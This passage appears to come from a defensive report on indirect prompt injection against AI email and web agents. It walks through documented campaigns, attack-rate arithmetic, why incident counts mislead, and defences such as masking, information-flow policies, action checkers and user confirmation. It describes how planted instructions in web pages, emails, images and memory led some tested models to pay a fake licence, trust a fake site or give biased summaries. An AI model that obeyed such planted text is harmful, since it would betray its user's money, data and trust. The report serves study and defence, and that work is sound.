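Stopping the session helps only while the agent is running, which may be a few minutes. After that, whether anyone can undo the action depends on what it was. The bookkeeper can mark an email as unread at any time, and a bank can sometimes recall a payment if the customer reports it quickly. If the agent sent a bank statement to a stranger, nobody can get it back, but the bookkeeper can ask the bank to watch the account.

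Warnings and fixes stay useful for much longer because they protect people the attack hasn't reached yet. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler's account of two campaigns, lists 11 web domains that other companies can block. After discovering a large phishing campaign, Microsoft (2026) kept blocking the senders' domains as the attackers replaced them. It also shared its findings with ActiveCampaign, the marketing platform the attackers were using to send the emails.

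A developer who has a copy of the attack can run it many times to measure how often it works, then change the agent or its detector and test again. A user's report that the agent did something odd is much less useful, especially since an attack that worked once often fails when repeated. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* describes a system that analyses the emails users report and uses the results to close gaps in detection. This process depends on a user finding the email suspicious, so it may miss an injection in an ordinary-looking message.

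Developers can sometimes get a sample of an attack before it harms anyone. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a weakness that their company found while testing the assistant of a bank with more than 20 million customers. A stranger could send a customer €0.02 with instructions in the payment description. When the customer later asked about recent transactions, the assistant could show them a convincing phishing message. An unnoticed attack therefore delays a fix only until someone finds the same weakness another way.

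Detection doesn't necessarily end a campaign, either. The phishing emails that Microsoft discovered kept arriving in large numbers for about three months, and the attackers continued after dropping the technique that had exposed them.

### Two hijacks a day

Suppose a company's agents read a million outside items a day, such as emails and web pages, and one in 10,000 is malicious. If 2% of those attacks succeed, the number of hijacks per day is

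1,000,000 × (1/10,000) × 0.02 = 2

The attacker gets two hijacks if the company finds and blocks the method after one day, and 180 if that takes 90 days. The attack is no better at controlling agents in the second case, so the extra hijacks come entirely from the delay.

The delay again depends on how likely victims are to report the attack. If the company acts on the first report, the averages are:

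| Chance that someone notices and reports a hijack | Average hijacks up to the first report | Days at two a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 |
| 0.56% | 180 | 90 |

An attack can thus run for 90 days if it is hidden well enough that only about one victim in 180 reports it.

The example assumes that every attack uses the same method and that the block works immediately. If ten unrelated methods each caused 0.2 hijacks a day, the company would have to discover each one separately, which would take an average of 500 days per method if each hijack had a 1% chance of being reported. An attacker whose method works would probably use it more, which would cause more harm per day but lead to an earlier first report.

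Measurements from the web suggest lower numbers. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and found 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, or about one page in 100,000. They also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these injections. The two closed-source models followed the planted instruction in 5 of 800 trials, or about 0.6%. At these rates, the company in the example would see about five hijacks in 90 days instead of 180, and many would be harmless because many of the injections weren't malicious. But agents don't visit web pages at random, and an attacker can email a chosen inbox directly.

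Planted text can also stay online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of 9,681 pages that contained an injection in October 2025. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection. Site operators had placed about 80% of the injections themselves and had no reason to remove them, so this figure doesn't measure how long attacks go undiscovered. The sample also left out injections removed before October 2025, which makes the typical lifetime look longer than it is.

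### Planted instructions on websites

Security teams have so far mostly measured attempts to influence AI systems. A planted instruction is evidence of an attempt, but it doesn't show whether an agent obeyed or anyone lost anything.

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for prompt injections in a web archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. It searched for known patterns, used its Gemini model to filter the matches, and had people check the results. Many of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts by businesses to promote themselves, or requests that AI systems stay away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but Google judged them unsophisticated. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though a few extra pages could produce that increase if the starting number was small.

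Khodayari and colleagues found a similar mixture. Most of the instructions were meant to disrupt AI systems or stop them from reusing a site's content, and attempts to manipulate reputations or steal data were less common. About 87% of the injections were invisible to an ordinary visitor. Invisible text is weak evidence of malice because much of it comes from site owners who want to address machines without bothering human readers.

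The two campaigns Zscaler described in July 2026 were clearly malicious. One used a fake documentation site for a software library to target coding agents as well as human developers. The site demanded $3 for a licence, payable by card or cryptocurrency. The attacker also had ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites. The other campaign impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to convince agents that the fake site was the real one.

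Zscaler tested both sites on its own agent with 26 models. Four models paid for the licence: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model accepted the fake DeBank site when the real one was available for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake one when it was shown with other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

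Zscaler's conclusion that these results show "measurable real-world impact" goes too far. The agent ran in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit, and Zscaler reports no victim whose agent paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the scam requested, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. If an agent did pay, its user might easily miss a $3 charge on a company card.

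Some attackers target a company's automated checks instead of a user's agent. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement containing text planted to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a deployed reviewer. If it did work, the advertising platform would record a routine approval, and the people who saw the advertisement would bear the loss.

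Ordinary businesses plant instructions too. In February 2026, Microsoft reported over 50 different hidden prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, placed behind buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. The prompts try to make the user's assistant remember the company favourably and recommend it later. If an instruction reaches the assistant's memory, stopping the session won't remove it, and the user may keep getting biased advice until someone finds and deletes the entry.

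### Emails written for a person and a machine

The phishing campaign that Barracuda described in October 2026 targeted both the recipient and the assistant that summarises their inbox. According to Mascellino, the sample email looked like ordinary internal mail, came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score. The recipient saw a password-protected attachment, which led to malware or stolen credentials. If they overlooked the message, its hidden instructions could make their assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent.

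A user would find this hard to notice, because the assistant is supposed to point out urgent email. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no assistant that complied.

Later that month, Sublime Security found invoice fraud emails that also carried instructions for email agents. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, reports that the emails went mainly to financial controllers. The emails contained invoices for around $88,000, invented reply chains, and text written as if it came from the target company's founder or chief executive. The fraud could work on a controller who has no AI assistant, so a confirmed payment wouldn't show that anyone had hijacked an agent.

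Until then, attacks on email agents had made up very little of what Sublime saw. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime wrote that the kind of prompt injection featured in headlines accounted for less than 1%. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections they were seeing were meant to get AI security tools to pass a malicious email.

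Sublime defines prompt injection broadly. Bertiger and Wescott's two examples contain no instructions, only unrelated text meant to make a phishing email look harmless to a filter. A stricter definition would exclude such cases, reducing the total number of injections but raising the share aimed at agents.

Criminals are showing interest in such attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* found tools for sale on closed forums, from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections (covered in August by Underhill, 2026, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*). One sample PDF looked like a normal non-disclosure agreement, and no security product on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged it.

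Proofpoint wasn't sure that an agent would process the instruction in that PDF, and it had not yet seen criminals use hidden instructions in email regularly or at scale. Advertisements show that sellers expect demand, but they are weak evidence that the tools work.

### Why incident counts are unreliable

A hijack becomes a known incident only if someone notices that something went wrong, traces it to planted content, and reports it. Suppose people notice 5% of hijacks, investigators trace half of those to an injection, and victims report half of the traced cases. The 180 hijacks in the earlier example would then produce

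180 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 2

known incidents. Tracing may be the hardest step. A company that finds a strange payment may blame an employee's mistake or a stolen password, especially if the planted text has since disappeared. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in the pages' ordinary HTML elements had gone. Unit 42 acknowledges that defenders have "limited defensive visibility" into which techniques succeed, so it rates the severity of attacks by what the attacker wanted.

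Known incidents also give a distorted picture of how attackers work. Suppose half of all successful attacks are stealthy, and that 1% of the stealthy attacks and 50% of the others become known. Stealthy attacks would then make up only about 2% of known incidents.

None of this shows that many unnoticed attacks exist. In the example, each hijack has a 1.25% chance of becoming known. If there had been 240 hijacks, the chance of hearing about none of them would be

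(1 − 0.0125)^240 ≈ 5%

A couple of hundred hijacks could therefore go unreported, though this is unlikely, and if there were no hijacks there would certainly be no reports. A lack of reports is consistent with hidden attacks being either common or rare, so anyone who believes they are common needs other evidence.

Auditing random samples of agents' work would help, but at a rate of two hijacks per million items, reviewers would have to check about 1.5 million items for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Checking only payments and messages to new recipients would be much faster, but it would miss attacks like the one that hides a deadline.

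Attack counts can also be too high if they treat every match from a detection search as an attack. Microsoft built a search for hidden AI instructions in email, and its daily matches rose from about 21,000 on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day. The flagged messages that Microsoft sampled were financial phishing emails that used the same kind of hidden characters to get past filters, and they contained no instructions for an AI system.

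Summaries can also report attempts as actual harm. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), describes the campaigns that Zscaler found as causing financial losses and classifies the harm as "realized", which Zscaler's sandbox test doesn't support. Another entry, the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), refers to over 50 companies, whereas Microsoft counted over 50 prompts from 31 companies. The OECD warns that the entries don't represent its official views, but a researcher who added up the database's incidents would include these errors in the total.

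### Does stealth matter if most attacks fail?

Attackers gain little from being unnoticed if their attacks don't work. Stronger models now resist most injections in tests, and 22 of the 26 models Zscaler tested didn't pay for the fake licence. Bertiger and Wescott suggest that developers defend against prompt injection by default, which pushes attackers towards other methods.

The example supports this view up to a point. If better models cut the success rate from 2% to 0.02%, a method that ran unnoticed for 90 days would cause 1.8 hijacks, fewer than it caused in one day at the original rate. For a company with a strong model that faces only crude, untargeted injections, improving the model may well help more than detecting attacks faster.

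But even an attack with a low success rate succeeds more times the longer it goes unnoticed, and attackers can look for the agents where that rate is highest. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, small models followed the planted instructions in 4.2% of trials, about seven times the rate for closed-source models. Many companies use small models because they are cheap. Most of the injections in these tests were unsophisticated, and attacks adapted to a particular agent succeed far more often.

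An agent that resists an attack but doesn't report it leaves the attacker free to try again. The closed-source models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of trials, compared with 4.8% for the small models. In most of the other trials, they neither followed the instruction nor mentioned it.

Confirmed harm may also be small because, as Proofpoint speculates, criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Google similarly expects attackers to weigh costs against benefits. The fake licence looks like a poor business by that standard. At $3 per hijack and two hijacks a day, it would bring in about $180 a month, barely more than the cheapest advertised injection tool costs. A single successful $88,000 invoice would bring in far more.

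Google also points out that older AI systems often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably even after an attacker had compromised them. More capable agents remove that obstacle and have access to more worth stealing, so progress in AI can make successful hijacks rarer but more valuable to attackers. If criminals have held back mainly because phishing people is easier, the low level of confirmed harm is weak evidence of how today's agents would cope with a serious attack.

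## Defences that do not depend on noticing the attack

An operator preparing for a serious attack can assume that the newsletter will look harmless to the bookkeeper, the detectors and the agent's own model. The damage then depends on what the agent can do after reading it. Several defences limit what it can do, and some block whole classes of harmful action however convincing the newsletter is. Most of these defences also slow the agent down or stop it from doing some ordinary tasks.

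### Narrowing what the agent reads

The mildest defence is to keep the agent from reading anything the user can't see. A browser can give the agent the text shown on the screen and leave out text that exists only in the page's code.

Software can also compress images to remove fine detail that people don't notice. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested this on an image-editing agent built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. Pixel changes optimised for that model made the agent follow misleading instructions in 94.2% of cases. JPEG compression cut this to 3.6%, or 8.0% for changes designed to survive compression. It also removed nearly all the helpful instructions, but those were hidden in the pixels too, and there is no reason to hide a real warning. The test doesn't show how well an agent can read small text in a compressed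 screenshot.

An agent can also request specific data through a website's API, an interface for programs, instead of reading whole pages. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that this protected agents unevenly. On the code-hosting site GitLab, API access cut the share of attacks that influenced an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 46.0% to 2.1%. On a forum, API access raised the share for an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash from 27.8% to 52.8%.

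Narrowing the view removes hiding places, but a polite sentence in the visible part of the newsletter still reaches the agent.

### Limiting permissions

An agent that can't send email can't forward a bank statement, whatever it has read. CyberInsider reports that, for each task, Chrome keeps one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also act. This helps against an attack that sends the agent to an unrelated site, but it helps less in a mailbox, where the bank statement, the newsletter and the send button are all on the same site. The operator therefore also needs to limit individual actions.

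*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) tests this idea on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Before each task, a model removed the tools that the task didn't seem to need. Successful injections fell from 152 to 20. The paper classes this as a probabilistic defence, because a model chooses the tools and can choose badly. Even a perfect choice can't stop an attack that uses the same tools as the task.

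Permissions also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes tool isolation for a coding agent as safe but "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. If the bookkeeper often has to grant extra access, they may eventually grant all of it.

### Deciding the actions before reading the content

A bookkeeper who wants the agent to answer suppliers must let it send email. A stricter design allows this but prevents the newsletter's contents from determining whether the agent sends an email, or to whom.

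FIDES, the system introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, labels data as trusted or untrusted. The planning model normally refers to untrusted text by a variable name, without reading it. Before each action, the system checks the labels against a policy. For example, a policy can require that the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient depend only on trusted data, while allowing untrusted text in the body.

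Sometimes the planner needs to know what an email contains. An isolated model with no tools can then read the email and return an answer of a fixed type. A choice among k options carries at most

log₂ k bits

so a yes-or-no answer carries one bit, far too little to hold an instruction. But Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, argue that even one wrong bit can steer an agent. If the question is whether an email asks for a meeting, a false "yes" could put an unwanted event in the calendar.

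Screens are harder to protect than structured data because they mix a site's own buttons with text from strangers. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have a planner write a complete program before anything reads the screen. The program includes branches for situations that might arise, such as a cookie banner, and a separate model reads the screen and reports which situation applies. That model can influence which branch runs but can't add a new one.

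Chow and colleagues' agent, Baya, also writes its program in advance, using a documented list of operations for each website. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a new program for every action, so it can adapt as the screen changes. If the user asks the agent to copy a customer review into a product's description field, the review supplies the text but can't change which field the agent fills. The model that locates the field on the screen doesn't receive the review.

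These designs differ greatly in how many ordinary tasks they can complete:

| Design | Completed without the defence | Completed with it | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, average of four AgentDojo environments | 84% | 50% | not measured |
| Foerster and colleagues, 109 desktop tasks | 100% | 28% in one try; 57% within five | 1.88 times the tokens |
| Secure-CUA, 400 web tasks | 55.1% | 53.6% | about 3 times the run time |
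| Baya, 581 web tasks | 66.7% | 77.8% | 3.8 times the run time |

The rows come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show which design is better. The FIDES figures are for GPT-4o. With a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%. A stronger model wouldn't help with many of the banking tasks, though, because they require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

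Foerster and colleagues' often-quoted figure of 57% covers only tasks that their unprotected Claude agent had already solved, and it counts a task as a success if any of five plans worked. The benchmark resets the computer between tries, but a user can't reset a real mailbox after failed attempts to send an email. The single-try figure of 28% is probably closer to what a user would experience.

Secure-CUA's small average loss is more encouraging, though individual results ranged from a loss of 13.4 percentage points to a gain of 20.4. Choudhary and colleagues measured task completion under benign conditions, so their argument for security is based on the system's design. That argument assumes that hand-written rules mark everything an attacker could control as untrusted.

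Baya completed more tasks than an ordinary agent with the same website interfaces, which suggests that security doesn't always reduce usefulness. The advantage ranged from 2.4 points with GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Chow and colleagues built the interfaces by hand. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) acknowledges that many websites have no suitable interface, or one that covers only some of their functions.

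Chow and colleagues report that no attack influenced Baya, while 16.2% influenced the ordinary agent with the same interfaces and 25.5% influenced one that used only the browser. An attack counted as influencing an agent if the agent took any step towards the attacker's goal. Even without Baya, attacks were completed in only one of 12 combinations of agent, model and site, at a rate of 5.6%. The test therefore shows that Baya stopped agents from taking steps towards the attacker's goal, but there were few completed attacks for it to prevent.

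No program written in advance can handle a request such as "find my boss's email and do what it says", because the actions the user wants depend on what the email says.

### Checking the values as well

Fixing the agent's actions in advance doesn't guarantee that it uses the right information. If the bookkeeper asks the agent to send a report to a colleague, an email from a lookalike address could supply the wrong recipient, and the agent would send the report there without departing from the fixed actions.

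Seip and colleagues' system, SA-CUA, tries to prevent this on ordinary computer screens. It starts with the whole screen masked and reveals only regions that its rules identify as trusted. The planner can't click or type in untrusted regions. When a consequential action needs a value from one of them, the system checks that value against an independent source, such as the user's contact book. The untrusted text can't influence the expected value, so an attacker can make the check fail but can't choose a value that passes.

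They tested SA-CUA with two planning models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Luna, whose results appear in that order:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without protection | Tasks completed without protection | Tasks completed with SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 web tasks that don't require reading the attack | 4.8% / 7.1% | 81.7% / 97.6% | 88.9% / 100% |
| 65 tasks with an attack mixed into needed content | 46.2% / 38.5% | 95.4% / 98.5% | 86.2% / 81.5% |
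| 78 tasks with a false value, such as a lookalike sender | 43.6% / 38.5% | 53.4% / 60.3% | 50.9% / 69.2% |
| 36 desktop tasks, no attack | – | 58.3% / 58.3% | 30.6% / 38.9% |
| 99 tasks on purpose-built websites, no attack | – | 90.9% / 91.9% | 50.5% / 49.5% |

No attack succeeded against SA-CUA with either model. If the 185 attack tasks were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.6%. The tasks share designs, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that, but the drop from around 40% is far too large to be chance.

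No attack succeeded against Foerster and colleagues' design in this experiment either, but it completed only 18.5% and 27.7% of the tasks in the second row. Choudhary and colleagues measured a completion rate of only 13.2% for it. Rival teams may not have tuned the design as well as its inventors did, but both results suggest that planning everything without seeing the screen is often impractical.

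The last two rows of the table show SA-CUA's main drawback. Many of those tasks depend on information that no second source can confirm. For example, if a user asks for a laptop with a particular feature, only the seller's description may mention it. SA-CUA also used 4.2 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, even with caching. It protects the agent's actions from manipulation but doesn't guarantee confidentiality, so the agent could still disclose private information by mistake.

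A strong model may resist many of these attacks without added defences. On ten tasks that Seip and colleagues considered hard, Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times by sending a sales report to a lookalike address. Ten tasks are too few to show that Opus 5 is safe, since zero failures in ten is compatible with a true failure rate of about 26%.

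All masking systems depend on labelling the screen correctly. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hides only the regions labelled as untrusted. With hand-made labels, the agents largely kept their ability to complete tasks, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the usual cost. When a language model produced the labels, it missed 0% to about 10.5% of the untrusted element groups on three websites. When Seip and colleagues tested the same method with other models, it left 37% to 44% of untrusted free-text items visible.

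The two teams counted different things, used different models and defined untrusted content differently, so their figures don't contradict each other. But a single missed comment could be enough for an attack. SA-CUA masked all the free text in the same test, because it masks anything it can't classify confidently. It also masked 62% to 77% of the trusted items, which helps explain why it fails ordinary tasks.

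### Checking proposed actions

An operator can keep an ordinary agent and check each action before it happens. Chrome's User Alignment Critic works this way, and Google Cloud says it was partly inspired by the research behind Foerster and colleagues' design. If the critic vetoes an action, the agent has to plan again. 9to5Google reports that control returns to the user after repeated failures. This also alerts the user to possible trouble, even if nobody recognised the attack on the page.

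In *SafeMobile*, Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested an action checker on phones. The checker is a small language model that receives the user's task, the layout of the current screen, the proposed action and the previous two steps. They trained it on 4,000 pairs of safe and unsafe examples.

| Defence | Attack success, judged by GPT-4 | Attack success, judged by people | Normal tasks completed |
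|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 72.2% | 77.8% |
| Added reasoning steps | 55.6% | 47.2% | 72.2% |
| Self-reminders | 52.7% | 41.7% | 61.1% |
| Altered copies of the prompt | 80.5% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| SafeMobile | 16.7% | 8.4% | 77.8% |

Another table in the paper swaps SafeMobile's two attack figures. Whichever table is right, the checker stopped most of the attacks without reducing task completion. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 36 attack tasks, so 8.4% would mean three successful attacks.

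The previous steps seem to help. Without them, people judged about seven of 36 attacks (19.4%) successful. Training the checker also mattered for usefulness, since an untrained version reduced normal task completion to 25.1%.

SafeMobile's memory covers only two steps, so it can connect a search for a bank statement with an attempt to forward it immediately afterwards, but not with one ten steps later. It is also instructed to allow an action unless it has a clear reason for concern, which prevents false alarms but helps attacks that look routine. Liang and colleagues include attacks through the user's own text as well as the screen, so their results don't separate out attacks by third parties.

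An agent should obey some of the instructions it finds in its environment. For example, a robot must heed a wet-paint sign even if its user told it to pick up the painted toy. Chang and colleagues handle such cases with three model calls. The first lists the signs in the picture, the second classifies them as legitimate or misleading, and the third plans the action.

In an image-editing test with visible signs, this defence reduced GPT-4o's compliance with misleading instructions from 8.0% to 0.7% and raised its compliance with helpful ones from 65% to 99%. A filter that removed every embedded instruction blocked the helpful ones along with the misleading ones. GPT-5 followed no misleading signs even without the defence, but its compliance with helpful ones rose from 3.7% to 97%. For several models, the main improvement was in detecting signs they should follow. One small model, DeepSeek-VL-7B,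 still followed only 38% of the helpful signs.

The defence is much weaker when the attack targets the judging model. It reduced misleading compliance only from 94.2% to 56.2% against pixel changes optimised for Qwen. If the model wrongly judges a sign to be helpful, the planner follows the sign instead of the user's instruction.

### Asking the user to confirm

Chrome's agent asks the user before it makes a purchase or sends a message. According to Particle.news' *Google Details Layered Chrome Safeguards for Gemini’s Agentic Browsing*, it also asks before visiting banking or medical sites and before signing in with a saved password.

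Users can come to approve permission requests out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of them. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if only 3% of the requests were bad.

According to Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) in a test, while Anthropic's automatic classifier caught 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed steady. Anthropic used the comparison to support making automatic checking the default. The figures don't show how often either would block a safe command.

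If people and the classifier made independent mistakes, using both would miss

0.864 × 0.11 ≈ 9.5%

of the dangerous commands, compared with 11% for the classifier alone. Routine human approval would therefore add very little. It could still be valuable if the operator saved it for the few actions where the user knows something the classifier doesn't, such as whether a payment is expected.

Users reject an agent's plans much more often, 39% of the time, and Hyrax concludes that they read plans carefully. But users might reject plans for ordinary reasons, such as disliking an approach, so the rate isn't evidence that they would catch an attack.

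Approving a plan means more when the system has to follow it. Foerster and colleagues point out that a person can inspect a fixed program before it runs. But their programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, so most users would need a short list of the actions the program could take, such as "reads nine messages, sends none".

### Pooling signals and keeping logs

A provider can detect an attack by comparing what agents did across users, even if every email looks harmless. All the experiments above measure protection for individual agents, so they don't show how much harm this comparison would prevent.

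Logs become more useful once someone discovers how an attack works. The company in the previous section, whose agents read a million items a day, suffers two hijacks a day for 90 days. If it keeps 30 days of logs, it can trace at most 60 of the 180 hijacks.

Searching stored content alone would produce too many results. Over 90 days, the company's agents would have read about 9,000 malicious items. A search that wrongly matched one harmless item in 100,000 would add about 900 harmless ones. To find the 180 hijacks among them, investigators would also need to know what each agent did after reading the item.

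A useful log links the content an agent read to its source and to the actions that followed. Systems such as FIDES already track which data can affect an action, so they could record these links as they run. Investigators working from an ordinary agent's log have to guess the links.

Defenders can also reuse the unsafe cases they find. Chang and colleagues suggest storing these in the judging model's memory, which would help it recognise similar signs later. All of this puts privacy at risk, because an email agent's long-term logs contain a lot of private correspondence. The company could delete messages sooner than records of actions, but then it could not search old messages for a newly discovered attack.

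### The mailbox once more

The bookkeeper has asked for a summary of nine messages, and the newsletter's instructions are in plain sight. Each defence acts alone here:

| What the newsletter tries to cause | Read-only access | Program fixed in advance | Action check | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent forwards the bank statement | Blocked | Blocked | Probably blocked | User decides |
| Agent marks the deadline email as read | Blocked | Blocked, unless the program marks messages as read | Probably allowed | No request |
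| Summary omits the deadline email | Allowed | Blocked if each message gets a separate entry | Allowed | No request |
| Summary calls the newsletter urgent | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | No request |

The confirmation request may work better here than in Anthropic's test. Summarising email doesn't normally require sending anything, so a request to forward a bank statement would be the only one the bookkeeper saw and would clearly be out of place. Someone whose agent sends 50 emails a day would have much less reason to look closely at each request.

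Even a fixed program can let the newsletter remove the deadline if one model reads all nine emails together, because the newsletter can influence what the model writes about the others. Nikolić and colleagues avoid this kind of interference by giving each untrusted item to the isolated model in a separate call. If the program did the same with every email and then listed nine entries, the newsletter could not remove the deadline.

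Suppose the bookkeeper also wants the summary sent to a colleague. Read-only access is no longer enough, but a policy like FIDES's can ensure that the recipient comes from the bookkeeper's request, and a contact book can supply the right address. The newsletter could still affect how the summary describes it, but it couldn't make the agent send the summary to a stranger.

None of these defences can guarantee that the newsletter's own entry is accurate, because the newsletter is the only source for what it says. The program can at least copy each sender's address and subject line directly from the mailbox and link every entry to the original message, so the bookkeeper can check an urgent claim before acting on it.
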